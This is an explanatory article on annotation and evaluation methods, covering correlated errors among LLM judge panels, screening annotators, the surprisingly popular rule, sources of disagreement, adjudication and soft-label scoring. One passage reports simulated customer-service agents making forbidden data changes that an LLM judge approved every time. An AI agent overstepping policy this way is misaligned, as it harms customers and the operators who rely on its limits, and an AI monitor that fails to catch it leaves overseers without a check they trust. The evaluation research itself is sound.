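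Zhang and colleagues also tried selecting workers after they had finished labelling, using a statistical model called MACE that estimates workers' competence from their labels alone. The strictest setting raised alpha to 0.75 but kept fewer than 8% of the workers and left 12 of the 30 sets of questions with no labels. The researchers compared the workers selected at a looser setting with experts, and the two groups' scores had a correlation of 0.10, again with a very wide interval.

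### Panels of language models

In the same study, scores from GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, had a correlation of 0.83 with the experts' scores. Results like this have encouraged developers to replace human panels with several language models, known as LLM judges. Developers hope that models from different companies will make different mistakes, but research from 2025 and 2026 suggests that they often make the same ones.

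In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. On the main dataset of 1,000 items, the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with about 94% in a simulation where the models made independent errors. When all nine gave the same answer, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected if their errors were independent.

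Dawid and Skene's model was right 70.7% of the time on one dataset, slightly less often than the majority vote. On another dataset it did slightly better than the vote, with 89.5% compared with 88.7%. On three of the four datasets, the best of the nine models was more accurate than every method of combining their labels, but an organiser would need gold labels to know which model was best.

Ambiguous items don't explain this result. In three of these datasets, each gold label was the majority vote of 100 people, and many items were ambiguous, so some of the models' "errors" may have been reasonable alternative readings. But Kohli also found about two effective judges on the fourth dataset, where each item had a fixed right answer.

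Kohli estimates that ten people would be worth about four to six independent judges on the same items. This comparison probably favors people over models, because the gold label was whatever most people had chosen. If most of them shared a misconception, it counted as correct, and any model that avoided it was marked wrong.

Newer, more accurate models can share even more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared LLM judges on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. Ten judges built from five small open-weight models had an average error correlation of 0.21 and were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges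 would have. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) had already found, across hundreds of models, that when two models were both wrong, they were more likely to agree if they were more accurate.

The effective number is a limited guide to accuracy. The three leading models were worth only 1.4 independent judges, yet their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time. A mixed panel of 11 strong and weak models was worth 3.8, but its vote was right 91.5% of the time. Hossain and colleagues also changed some of the gold labels so that a vulnerable group of judges was wrong on the same items. This made the majority less reliable, but the estimated number of independent judges rose from 3.4 to 6.0. A high effective number therefore doesn't show that unanimous verdicts are right, though a low one is still a good reason to distrust them.

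Asking one model the same question repeatedly gives even less new information. Zhang and Martinez, in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, found that ten answers from the same model about the same item gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent answers on a balanced set of items. When they fitted a Dawid–Skene-type statistical model that assumed independence, it underestimated the judges' total error rate in all 42 combinations of model, instructions and dataset. One would expect this if a judge repeats the same mistake and the statistical model treats the repetition as confirmation.

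Zhang and Martinez added a parameter for the correlation between repeated answers. With it, the 95% intervals for the prevalence and the false-acceptance rate contained the true value 90% of the time on the balanced set. Estimating this parameter generally takes at least five answers per item. If the judge always gives the same answer to an item, no number of repetitions is enough, because the judge's reliability can't be estimated from answers that never vary.

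*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) also found correlated errors when models forecast events. Three models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for people. Some of the models' correlation may come from the events themselves, since a surprising outcome makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. The paper takes the human figures from other research, so they may not be directly comparable.

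*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%. At least one model chose the right option on 98.4%, so on about 14% of questions the majority vote was wrong even though the right answer was among the votes. With 15 models, some of those right answers were probably lucky guesses.

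### Screening with known-answer items

Known-answer items provide information that doesn't depend on the panel's opinion. An organiser can use them to exclude annotators who make too many errors, before or during the work.

Suppose a researcher tests people on ten items and admits those who get at least eight right. Someone who guesses at random has a 5% chance of passing, and someone who is right 90% of the time has a 93% chance. But someone who is right 80% of the time has only a 68% chance. If nine of the ten items are sound, someone who marks every item as sound without reading will score nine and be admitted.

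Setting separate requirements for faulty and sound items closes that loophole. The organiser could use five of each and require at least four right answers in each group. Anyone who always gives the same label would then fail. The annotator from the 1,000-answer example would also fail about half of the time, because five faulty items are too few to measure a sensitivity of 70% reliably.

Easy known-answer items screen out people who are careless or don't understand the instructions, but they screen out people with a mistaken belief only if some of the items test that belief. For example, an organiser who wants reliable labels on advice about missing persons needs an item that tests the false belief that you must wait 24 hours before reporting someone missing. To include that item, she has to know about the misconception in advance, which is often the hardest part.

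The organiser can look for misconceptions by having a specialist check a random sample of the items on which all the labellers agreed, which are the ones organisers are most tempted to leave unchecked. If the specialist checks 100 and finds no errors, the error rate among the unanimous labels is probably below about 3%. If the specialist finds nine errors, as Kohli's figures would suggest for that panel of models, the organiser knows that agreement alone is not enough to rely on a label.

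Gold labels can also go directly into the statistical model. Zhang and Martinez show that a randomly chosen subset of items with known labels removes the mirror-image problem, even for a judge that is wrong more often than chance. But if the judge barely separates positive items from negative ones, these labels improve the estimate of prevalence without making individual items easier to classify.

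Hossain and colleagues suggest using about 100 trusted labels to find out which judges make the same errors and to choose a voting method. Their automatic selector chose a plain majority vote for all eight sets of factual claims they applied it to. The more sophisticated methods they tested did no better on these sets, so trusted labels may be more useful for judging how much to trust a vote than for replacing it.

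### When a minority knows the answer

If most annotators share a misconception but some know better, it can help to ask each person for a label and also to predict what share of the other annotators will flag the item. The organiser then chooses the label that is more common than people predicted. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) proposed this "surprisingly popular" rule in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*.

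Take an answer that wrongly tells a user in Britain to wait 24 hours before reporting a missing person. Suppose 60% of annotators pass it and 40% flag it, so a majority vote lets the fault through. Those who believe in the waiting period expect hardly anyone to object, and predict that 10% will flag the answer. Those who know the truth also know that the myth is common, and predict 28%. The average prediction is

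0.60 × 10% + 0.40 × 28% ≈ 17%

Since 40% is more than 17%, "faulty" is the surprisingly popular label, and it is correct.

The rule works here because of what the predictions reveal about people's knowledge. Assume everyone knows that 40% of annotators would flag such an answer if it were faulty and 5% would if it were sound, but nobody is certain which is the case. Each person's prediction then lies somewhere between 5% and 40%, depending on how likely they think a fault is. If the answer is faulty, the actual 40% is above the average prediction. If it is sound, the actual 5% is below it. (The predictions of 10% and 28% follow if everyone starts with a 20% chance of a fault and updates on their own opinion.)

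The same idea can reward people for honest answers that nobody can check. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data*, proposed paying annotators partly according to

ln(actual share who gave the label / predicted share)

where the predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. In the example it is about 15% for "faulty" and 82% for "sound". Annotators who flag the answer therefore score ln(0.40 / 0.15), or about 0.98, and those who pass it score ln(0.60 / 0.82), or about −0.32. A second part of the payment rewards accurate predictions, which gives people a reason to take that question seriously.

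An annotator who expected most others to pass the answer would gain nothing by hiding her own opinion, because the payment goes to labels that are more common than expected. She has reason to believe her opinion is more common than others realise, since her own view is evidence they don't have. Prelec's proof that honesty is the best strategy assumes that everyone else is honest, that the group is large, and that people start from the same background beliefs. Annotators who agree on an answer in advance, or who all consult the same chatbot, break these conditions.

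The surprisingly popular rule can fail if nobody on the panel knows the truth, because there is then no informed minority to find. It can also fail if the informed minority doesn't realise that it is a minority. If the 40% who flag the answer think it is obviously wrong and predict that 90% will flag it, the average prediction rises to 42%. The actual share of 40% is lower than that, so the rule labels the answer "sound".

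A misinformed minority can win for the opposite reason. Suppose 8% of annotators flag an answer that correctly says people landed on the Moon in 1969, but the panel predicted only 4%. "Faulty" is then surprisingly popular, so the rule selects it even though 92% gave the right label. The rule doesn't distinguish expert knowledge from a conspiracy theory that is more widespread than people think.

Small panels also cause trouble, because a single flag can be enough for the rule to mark an answer as faulty. With five annotators and the same beliefs as in the missing-person example, one flag is 20% of the panel, which is already more than the average prediction. The rule would catch 92% of such faults, but it would also flag the 23% of sound answers that at least one annotator wrongly flags. Among 950 sound answers, that means about 215 false alarms, more than twice as many as a single annotator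 raises in the original example.

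## Why annotators disagree and how to tell error from dispute

A majority vote treats every minority label as a mistake, which makes sense only if the item has one right answer. When annotators split two to one on an AI answer, the one in the minority may have clicked the wrong button, or she may hold a view she would still defend after hearing the others. Her label looks the same in both cases, so the organiser needs more information to tell an error from a real disagreement.

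### Five sources of disagreement

Suppose a user asks a chatbot, "I've hardly slept this week. Can I take two of my sleeping tablets tonight?" It replies, "One extra tablet is unlikely to hurt you, but don't make a habit of it." Several annotators mark the reply as safe or unsafe, and they disagree.

| Source | How it could split the annotators | Test | Result that points to this source |
|---|---|---|---|
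| A slip | One of them misreads the reply or clicks the wrong button | Ask the same person again weeks later, without showing her first label | She changes her label |
| Missing knowledge or context | Only some know how such tablets interact with alcohol, which the user mentioned earlier | Show everyone the whole conversation and a pharmacist's note | The labels converge |
| An ambiguous item | "One extra tablet" could mean two tablets in total or three | Ask what each person took the reply to mean, and collect many more labels | People who read it differently label it differently, and the split persists |
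| An unclear instruction | Some take "unsafe" to mean "likely to cause injury", others "gives dosing advice without mentioning a pharmacist" | Rewrite the rule and have everyone label the reply again separately | The labels converge |
| Different values or experience | Some think adults may take small risks, while others have seen a relative misuse tablets and want more caution | Let them discuss it | They understand one another and keep their labels |

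None of these tests is conclusive alone. Someone with a false belief about the tablets will repeat her label when asked again, just like someone with a considered opinion. Collecting more labels shows whether a split is stable, but a common misconception also produces a stable split. It therefore seems sensible to rule out the other explanations before concluding that people differ in values.

Disagreements in the same dataset can also have several causes. *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026) examined how people interpret the link between two pieces of text when no word such as "because" states it. The researchers reviewed 300 labels, three for each of 100 items, and attributed 31% to ambiguity in the text. They attributed other disagreements to missing context or to some annotators overlooking subtle cues. These explanations are the researchers' own judgement,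 which they didn't test by changing the context or the instructions.

### Asking the same person again

Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, measured how often annotators contradict themselves. Nine people, three native speakers each of Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic, labelled YouTube comments as sexist or not sexist. The researchers repeated 96 comments from earlier batches in later ones, and annotators gave the same label as before 93.4% of the time on average. Yet the three annotators who labelled each comment disagreed on 34.1% of the 6,731 comments.

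A short calculation shows how much of this disagreement slips could explain. Suppose all three annotators share the same view of a comment, and each gives the wrong label by accident with probability e. An annotator contradicts herself when exactly one of her two labels is a slip:

chance of self-contradiction = 2e(1 − e)

The three annotators disagree unless all of them slip or none of them does:

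chance of a split = 1 − (1 − e)³ − e³ = 3e(1 − e)

If slips were the only cause of disagreement, the annotators would split on comments 1.5 times as often as they contradicted themselves, whatever the rate of slips. They contradicted themselves 6.6% of the time, so slips alone would split them on about 10% of the comments. Slips could explain all the splits only if the annotators had contradicted themselves about 23% of the time. Most of the disagreement therefore has some other cause, at least if the repeated comments were typical and the annotators didn't remember their earlier labels.

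Annotators may disagree partly because they have different thresholds for calling a comment sexist. One Moroccan annotator labelled 33.2% of the comments as sexist and another 55.3%. But the Egyptian annotators all labelled between 32.4% and 36.2% as sexist and still disagreed on almost 30% of all comments, so they must often have picked different ones. Inattention is an unlikely reason for the disagreement, because all nine annotators got at least 95% of the known-answer comments right, although these were clear cases.

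In *VariErr NLI* (2024), four annotators judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, for 500 pairs of sentences, and explained each label. Two months later, they reviewed all the labels and explanations for each pair, including their own, without being told who had written them. A label counted as an error if everyone who had given it now rejected their own explanation. This procedure lets people learn from one another's reasons without a discussion in which a colleague might persuade them. It can still miss errors, because someone who has confidently misread a sentence may misread it again.

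Chew and colleagues analysed the same data using two definitions of error. When they counted every departure from the consensus as an error, the odds of an error were about nine times higher for ambiguous items than for others. When they counted only the labels that annotators later rejected themselves, the odds were about a third lower for ambiguous items. So people who departed from the consensus on an ambiguous item usually seem to have meant it. (The ninefold figure is partly circular, because the researchers identified ambiguous items from the pattern of labels.)

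Chew and colleagues also suggest using such reviews to assess a whole dataset. If annotators reject one another's labels mainly on certain items, whoever wrote the labels, they probably share a standard that is hard to apply to those items. If certain pairs of annotators consistently approve each other's labels and reject everyone else's, the annotators are probably applying different standards.

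### Collecting many more labels

If people disagree only because of random mistakes, additional labels should cluster around one answer. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested this in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (2019) with 50 Mechanical Turk workers per item. The workers read a sentence such as "Three dogs on a sidewalk" and used a slider to rate how likely a second sentence was to be true, from "definitely not true" to "definitely true". Removing unreliable workers and items with too few ratings left 496 sentence pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

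For each pair, they set aside ten ratings and fitted two models to the rest. One was a single bell curve, which they expected if everyone was estimating the same value with some random error. The other could combine several bell curves, each representing a different cluster of opinion. They then checked which model gave the ten unused ratings a higher probability.

A single curve did just as well for most pairs. Where the two models differed, the one with several curves nearly always made better predictions, so the extra clusters also appeared in ratings that weren't used to fit the model. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski also found that disagreement persisted when they varied how much context people saw.

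The experiment shows that some splits would probably recur with a new group of workers, but not that both sides are right. For example, if a fifth of the workers overlook the word "not", their ratings will form a second cluster, and a new group will probably produce a similar one.

Annotators can also agree strongly on an ambiguous item. In an example from *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022), 82 of 100 annotators took a statement about technological advancement to imply advancement in electronics, although technology can advance in other fields. An organiser who checks only low-agreement items for ambiguity would miss this one.

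Sometimes more labels can't help because the organiser hasn't decided what the question means. Parrish, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Is a picture of a bird a bird?*, asked whether labels such as "bird", "child" and "athlete" applied to photographs. Nineteen annotators from the United States, India and Canada judged each of 10,668 combinations of image and label, and another 14 judged most of them again. For 38.5% of the combinations, neither "yes" nor "no" reached 66% of the answers. The images came from a contest to find mistakes by image-recognition software, so ordinary photographs would probably cause less disagreement. If people disagree about whether a drawing of a bird counts as a bird, the organiser could settle the matter with one sentence in the instructions.

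### Enforcing one rule or recording many views

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2022) argue that organisers should choose between prescriptive and descriptive labelling before they start. Annotators apply the organiser's rule in prescriptive labelling, whatever they think of it, and give their own opinions in descriptive labelling.

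For the reply about sleeping tablets, a prescriptive instruction might be "Mark the reply unsafe if it approves more than the dose printed on the packet". A descriptive question might be "Would you be comfortable with a chatbot saying this to someone in your family?"

Prescriptive labels are suitable for enforcing a content policy or training a filter to apply it. If annotators disagree, either someone has made a mistake or the rule has a gap, and the organiser can fix both. But annotators can apply a bad rule consistently, so high agreement doesn't show that users would accept the results.

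Descriptive labels are useful for finding out what people think and how opinion differs between groups. They are harder to check, because disagreeing with everyone else doesn't make an annotator wrong. The organiser can still repeat items or include attention checks to identify careless annotators. A model trained on the majority label for each item will follow the most common opinion on the panel, which may not be the policy the developer wanted.

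Röttger and colleagues illustrated the difference by having three groups of 20 people label the same posts for hate speech. Agreement (kappa) was about 0.2 in the first group, who said whether they personally found a post hateful, and about 0.8 in the second, who had detailed guidelines. The third group was asked whether posts met the criteria for hate speech but got only a short definition, and agreed as little as the first. Annotators evidently need to know the criteria in some detail before they can put their own opinions aside.

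Many labelling jobs resemble the third group's task. If an organiser asks "Is this reply harmful?" and adds a two-line definition, she gets a mixture of annotators' personal opinions and their guesses about what she wants, and she can't separate them afterwards.

### Whether to keep the disagreement

Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, argued that disagreement often comes from real ambiguity in the items and is therefore worth studying. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, made a similar case and extended it to how researchers collect data, train models and evaluate them. The findings of Pavlick and Kwiatkowski and of Bazaid and Zubiaga support this argument, because random slips don't explain them well. Scoring against a majority label treats a two-to-one split the same as a unanimous verdict, so a model that gives the third annotator's answer is marked wrong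 even if that answer is defensible.

Sceptics reply that much disagreement comes from carelessness, difficult tasks or poor guidelines. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), two experts labelled items separately, then discussed their disagreements and resolved nearly all of them. In 69.3% of the label changes, an expert came to accept that there was a contradiction, which suggests that one of the two had usually overlooked it. If a third of annotators overlook a contradiction, labelling the item "two-thirds contradictory" records how often they missed it, and a developer has no reason to want a model to reproduce those misses.

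Disagreement between annotators can be an error in one task and a legitimate dispute in another. One annotator can point out a contradiction to another, so discussion is a good way to test whether someone missed it. But two people who disagree about whether a joke is sexist may have noticed exactly the same things, so discussion may not settle the question. An organiser who doesn't yet know which kind of disagreement she has should at least store every annotator's original label, since she can calculate a majority later but can't recover individual labels from it.

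### Labels and the people who give them

If values and experience affect labels, the result depends on whom the organiser recruits. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) asked people to rate how toxic social media posts were and surveyed their beliefs. Those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were less likely to rate anti-Black posts as toxic, but more likely to rate posts in African American English as toxic. This disagreement is hard to treat as random error because it consistently disadvantages one group.

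Detecting such patterns requires many annotators per item. With only three annotators, a difference between men and women may just mean that one of the men is strict. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) therefore built DICES, a dataset in which large, varied groups of people rated the safety of chatbots' replies. One part contains 350 conversations, each rated by more than 100 people in the United States, and records the raters' gender, age and ethnicity.

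Even then, small differences between groups are hard to establish. Suppose an organiser compares two groups of 20 people, and that within each group people's flagging rates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between the group averages is then

√(10²/20 + 10²/20) ≈ 3.2 points

so a gap of up to about six points could easily be due to chance. Having the same 40 people rate more conversations wouldn't help much, because a group that happened to include several strict people would still include them.

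A real difference between groups may also be of little help in predicting an individual's labels. If one group flags 40% of replies and another group of equal size flags 50%, someone who always guesses "not flagged" will be right about 55% of the time. Knowing the annotator's group doesn't improve on that, because "not flagged" is still at least as good a guess for either group. But a group difference can still change the final labels. If 45% of one group and 55% of the other would flag a reply, large panels drawn from each would reach opposite majorities.

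Annotators with similar backgrounds can still disagree widely. In Bazaid and Zubiaga's study, three of the nine annotators were Moroccan nationals born and living in Morocco, and all nine were between 20 and 31 years old. The three Moroccans differed by 22 percentage points in how often they called a comment sexist. Because the group had only one woman and two men, the study can't show whether gender, religion, politics or personality caused the difference.

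After a pilot study in which some people's labels differed markedly from the others', the researchers required participants to share a nationality, birthplace and country of residence. This was a reasonable way to find people who understood the local culture. However, tightening the criteria because some people disagree can also exclude legitimate opinions, which makes the community appear more united than it is.

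### What an adjudication meeting proves

Organisers who need one final label often use adjudication, in which annotators discuss their disagreements or a senior person decides. Im (2026) describes an unusually well-documented example in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*. The study used simulated customer service, in which an AI agent could look up and change airline bookings or shop orders. Each episode was one complete conversation, starting with the customer's request.

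Two annotators, Im and a colleague from the same company, separately judged 120 episodes. For each one, they said whether the agent had handled the request correctly, whether it had followed the company's written policy, and whether its decision to change or not change the data was right. They didn't see any automatic scores.

They agreed least about the policy, so they met to clarify the rule. They decided to judge only the situation at the end of the conversation, so an agent that made a mistake and then corrected it counted as compliant. They then separately answered the policy question again for all 120 episodes. The last column, calculated from the agreement rates, shows how many labels they still had to settle.

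| Question | Agreement | Kappa | Labels still disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handled the request correctly? | 84.2% | 0.69 | 19 |
| Followed the policy? (first round) | 65.0% | 0.32 | – |
| Followed the policy? (after clarifying the rule) | 74.2% | 0.31 | 31 |
| Made the right decision about changing data? | 75.0% | 0.48 | 30 |

Clarifying the rule reduced the number of policy disagreements from 42 to 31, but kappa didn't improve. This is because both annotators answered "compliant" more often, which raised the agreement expected by chance from about 49% to 63%. The new rule clearly made them more lenient. It's uncertain whether it also helped them recognise the same violations, because Gwet's AC1, which corrects for chance differently, did improve, from 0.32 to 0.60.

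This left 80 disputed labels in 62 of the 120 episodes. The annotators were allowed to leave labels unresolved, but they settled all of them in a second meeting and wrote down a justification for each.

Some of these decisions probably corrected oversights, for example when one annotator pointed to a line in the policy that the other had missed. In other cases the annotators had to extend the rules. The existing guidelines didn't specify whether the agent should still carry out a request if the customer confirmed it and then ended the conversation before the agent had acted. The annotators decided that it should, and applied this to seven episodes. An annotator who had given the opposite label before the meeting hadn't overlooked anything, because the rule didn't exist yet.

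Full agreement after a meeting shows that these two people could settle on an answer. To see why this is weak evidence that the answer is right, imagine a question of values on which 60% of people would say "safe" and 40% "unsafe". Two randomly chosen people disagree 48% of the time:

2 × 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.48

Suppose every pair discusses the question until they agree, and when they start out divided, each is equally likely to persuade the other. Then 60% of pairs settle on "safe" and 40% on "unsafe". Two different pairs would still disagree 48% of the time, as often as two individuals who had never discussed the question. Discussion removes the visible disagreement within pairs without making the label more reproducible.

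An organiser can check for this by having a second pair discuss the same items without knowing what the first pair decided. If discussion mostly reveals facts that someone overlooked, the two pairs should usually reach the same label. The organiser can also ask everyone to relabel the items privately later, to see who agreed only to finish the job. Im's study used neither check. An outside pair would have been especially informative there, because one annotator was the study's author and the other was a colleague.

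Im checked whether the results depended on the meeting by repeating the main analysis with only the labels on which the annotators had agreed independently. The main conclusions held. For example, an LLM judge had approved all 11 episodes in which the agent made a forbidden change to the data, and ten of those were undisputed. But the ranking of the automatic evaluators on policy compliance changed, so Im draws no conclusion from it.

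The policy labels remain hard to use even after adjudication. None of the four automatic evaluators in the main comparison matched them better than a rule that called every episode compliant, which would be right about 69% of the time. The evaluators may be poor at detecting violations, or the policy may allow readings other than the one the two annotators settled on.

Forum AI, a company that builds automatic evaluators from expert judgements, treats these possibilities separately. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. A senior expert decides individual disputed items, and the company rewrites a definition if experts keep disagreeing about it. If the company thinks reasonable experts differ on an item, it refers the item to a larger group, which takes a majority vote if it can't agree.

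The vote gives the company the single label it needs to test its evaluator. But the evaluator is then marked wrong whenever it agrees with the outvoted experts, even though the company has accepted their disagreement as reasonable.

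## Scoring an AI system when there is no single right label

Most tests of classifiers and LLM judges, including Forum AI's, keep only one label per item. If 100 people label two chatbot replies for toxicity, and 99 call the first toxic while 51 call the second toxic, the majority label is "toxic" for both. A classifier that answers "not toxic" then loses one mark on each reply, although it disagrees with 99 people about the first and 51 about the second.

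A classifier that calls both replies toxic gets a perfect score against the majority labels but agrees with only 150 of the 200 individual labels, or 75%. No classifier that gives one answer per reply could do better. The majority label for the second reply is also unreliable. If 51% of the population would call that reply toxic, a new panel of 100 people has about a 46% chance of a tie or a majority for "not toxic".

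Majority labels can also make different systems look alike. Bazaid and Zubiaga compared GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, with smaller models they had trained on their Arabic comments. The two kinds had fairly similar macro-F1 scores (F1 averaged over the sexist and non-sexist categories), but GPT-5.6 Terra flagged too many comments about women and gender, such as religious advice on modesty, while the smaller models missed implicit sexism. Counting misses and false alarms separately would have shown much of this difference, even with majority labels. The models also made more errors on comments that had divided the annotators, which a developer can see only with the individual labels.

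### Scoring against the whole distribution

Soft-label scoring compares the probabilities a model gives with the shares of people who chose each label. If a share p of people chose label k and the model gave that label a probability of q, two common scores are

cross-entropy = −Σ p_k ln q_k

Manhattan distance = Σ |p_k − q_k|

where Σ means adding up over all the labels. Lower is better for both. The table applies them to two classifiers that match both majority labels.

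| | People | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reply is toxic | 99% | 95% | 95% |
| Second reply is toxic | 51% | 55% | 95% |
| Majority labels matched | – | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Average cross-entropy | – | 0.39 | 0.79 |
| Average Manhattan distance | – | 0.08 | 0.48 |

The classifiers differ only on the second reply, where B assigns near certainty to a label on which people were about evenly split. A third classifier that gave this reply a 49% chance of being toxic would match only one of the two majority labels, even though its estimate would be closer to people's opinions than A's or B's.

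Cross-entropy is hard to interpret because even a perfect prediction scores above zero when people disagree. For a 51–49 split, the lowest possible value is 0.69. This is why A's cross-entropy is 0.08 on the first reply and 0.70 on the second, although A is four percentage points off on both. A dataset with more contested items therefore gives every model a worse score. Subtracting the lowest possible value fixes this and gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Both measures become infinite if a model gives 0% to a label that even one person chose, so a single accidental click can make the average infinite.

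For reasons like these, the organisers of a research competition on annotator disagreement replaced cross-entropy with distances in its latest edition. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work which found that cross-entropy had several counterintuitive properties and that Manhattan distance was more suitable when there are two labels.

Manhattan distance can reward overconfidence when few people label each item. If 30% of the population would flag a reply but only one person labels it, a model that predicts the true 30% gets an average distance of 0.84, while a model that predicts 0% gets a better score of 0.60. Average cross-entropy is still lowest for a prediction of 30%.

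Manhattan distance also ignores the order of the labels on a scale. In one of the competition's examples, four people rated how sarcastic it was to answer "hi!" with "hi" on a scale from 1 to 6, and gave ratings of 1, 1, 2 and 3. A model that puts all its probability on 4 and one that puts it all on 6 both get the maximum Manhattan distance of 2. The Wasserstein distance instead measures how far the predicted ratings would have to move along the scale to match the real ones. That averages 2.25 steps for a prediction of 4 and 4.25 steps for a prediction of 6.

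The choice of score can change which system wins. Bazaid and Zubiaga describe EXIST 2023, a competition to detect sexism in English and Spanish tweets, in which six people labelled each tweet. The team that ranked first when systems had to give a single label ranked 14th to 16th when the organisers scored predicted distributions of labels.

A single-label score can also stop improving while a model still has something to learn. In *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse*, Pastor and Oostdijk (2026) trained models to detect tweets that leave part of an argument unstated. In one tweet, the writer rejects a Covid vaccine because they would like to have babies, which leaves readers to fill in the claim that the vaccine causes infertility. Five people had judged each of 1,482 tweets. F1 stalled at about 0.67 for every model the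 researchers fine-tuned, regardless of the amount of data, extra features or type of label. A model that predicted how the five votes would split did no worse on F1 and captured the disagreement better.

That model predicts which way readers lean and, separately, how certain that prediction is. A single percentage can't express both, because two tweets can each have an expected share of 50% even though the votes on one are very likely to split 3–2 and the votes on the other could easily be unanimous either way.

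The majority labels probably account for part of the ceiling on F1. If 60% of readers would notice a missing premise, a majority of a random panel of five would notice it only 68% of the time. Even a model that estimated the 60% figure exactly, and answered accordingly, would be marked wrong on about a third of such tweets.

In Bazaid and Zubiaga's experiment, training on soft labels left macro-F1 largely unchanged. It brought the smaller models closer to the annotators on contested comments but took them further away on unanimous ones. A developer who cares most about clear-cut abuse could reasonably prefer ordinary training.

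### Competitions in predicting disagreement

Learning With Disagreements (LeWiDi), the competition that dropped cross-entropy, has run three times. The first edition, in 2021, attracted few teams. It combined six datasets of text and images, and only one, on humour, was about a subjective question. The second, in 2023, used only text and concentrated on misogyny, hate speech and offensive language. Its report, *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023), concluded that researchers still had to work out how best to evaluate systems when people often disagree.

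In 2025, the organisers set one task to predict each item's soft label and another to predict each individual annotator's label. The individual labels contain more information. If three women flag a comment and three men pass it, the soft label is 50%, the same as for a comment that splits annotators for no visible reason.

The table shows the lowest error any team achieved on each dataset. The figure after "baseline" is the error from always predicting the most common distribution or label in the training data. For individual annotators, error is the share of wrong labels on the irony and inference datasets, and the average distance as a fraction of the scale on the other two.

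| Question for annotators | Items | Distance from soft labels | Error for individual annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| How sarcastic is this response? (1 to 6) | 7,036 | 0.75 (baseline 1.17) | 0.16 (baseline 0.24) |
| Is this reply ironic? | 18,778 | 0.42 (baseline 0.52) | 0.29 (baseline 0.32) |
| Do these questions mean the same? (−5 to 5) | 500 | 0.98 (baseline 3.23) | 0.08 (baseline 0.36) |
| Does one statement follow from another? | 500 | 0.23 (baseline 0.60) | 0.12 (baseline 0.35) |

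For irony, the best system's predicted share of "ironic" labels was off by about 21 percentage points on average, and the baseline's by 26. With two labels, this error is half the Manhattan distance. Some of it is unavoidable because a reply typically had about five annotators. If 30% of all readers would find a reply ironic, the share in a random panel of five would be off by 17 points on average. Only one team predicted individual labels significantly better than the baseline. The organisers suspect that the large number of annotators (506) made this harder.

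Systems did much better on the two datasets of 500 items, where the same four people labelled everything. Those people had also written an explanation for each label, and the leading systems used them. Most labelling jobs don't collect explanations, so a developer shouldn't expect the same accuracy from ordinary labels.

The three best systems overall predicted each annotator's label, then combined the predictions into a soft label. The best way to represent an annotator is less clear. The winning system, built on a large language model, improved a great deal when given examples of a person's earlier labels, but hardly at all when given age, gender and other demographic details. Another team found that nationality and ethnicity improved its smaller model. Leonardelli and colleagues point out that every annotator in the test data also appeared in the training data. The competition therefore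 didn't test how well any system predicts people whose labels it has never seen, such as a product's users.

### When an annotator would accept more than one label

A soft label records which option each person picked, but a person may have found two options reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines how this affects tests of LLM judges. Developers usually validate a judge by comparing its ratings with people's. Most rating tasks are forced choice, meaning each rater must pick exactly one option. The alternative is to ask each rater for a response set, which contains every option they consider reasonable.

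Consider a chatbot reply for which 40% of raters accept only "toxic", 20% accept only "not toxic" and 40% accept both. When forced to choose, the last group has to settle on something. If f is the probability that one of them picks "toxic", then

share who say "toxic" = 40% + f × 40%

If the raters who find both labels reasonable all pick "not toxic", f is 0 and only 40% of all raters say "toxic", so the majority label is "not toxic", although 80% find "toxic" reasonable. If they choose at random, 60% of all raters say "toxic", and if they all pick "toxic", 80% do. The majority label therefore depends on how these raters choose between the two labels, which the organiser never asked them.

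Guerdan and colleagues write the same relationship as a matrix so that it works for any number of options, and they add rater error as a separate source of distortion. If each rater in the example clicked the wrong option 5% of the time, the share saying "toxic" would rise from 40% to 41%. This is a much smaller distortion than the forced choice, which had already put that share 40 points below the share who find the label reasonable.

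Forced-choice labels alone can't be used to work out which raters found more than one answer reasonable. When 40% of raters say "toxic", the share who find "toxic" reasonable could be anything from 40% to 100%, because any number of those who said "not toxic" might have accepted both. Guerdan and colleagues prove that the response sets can be recovered only if the task specifies what to do when several options seem right, for example by adding "maybe" and telling raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. The "unsure" option discussed earlier is different because it is for annotators who don't know the answer, while raters who choose "maybe" may be certain that both answers are reasonable.

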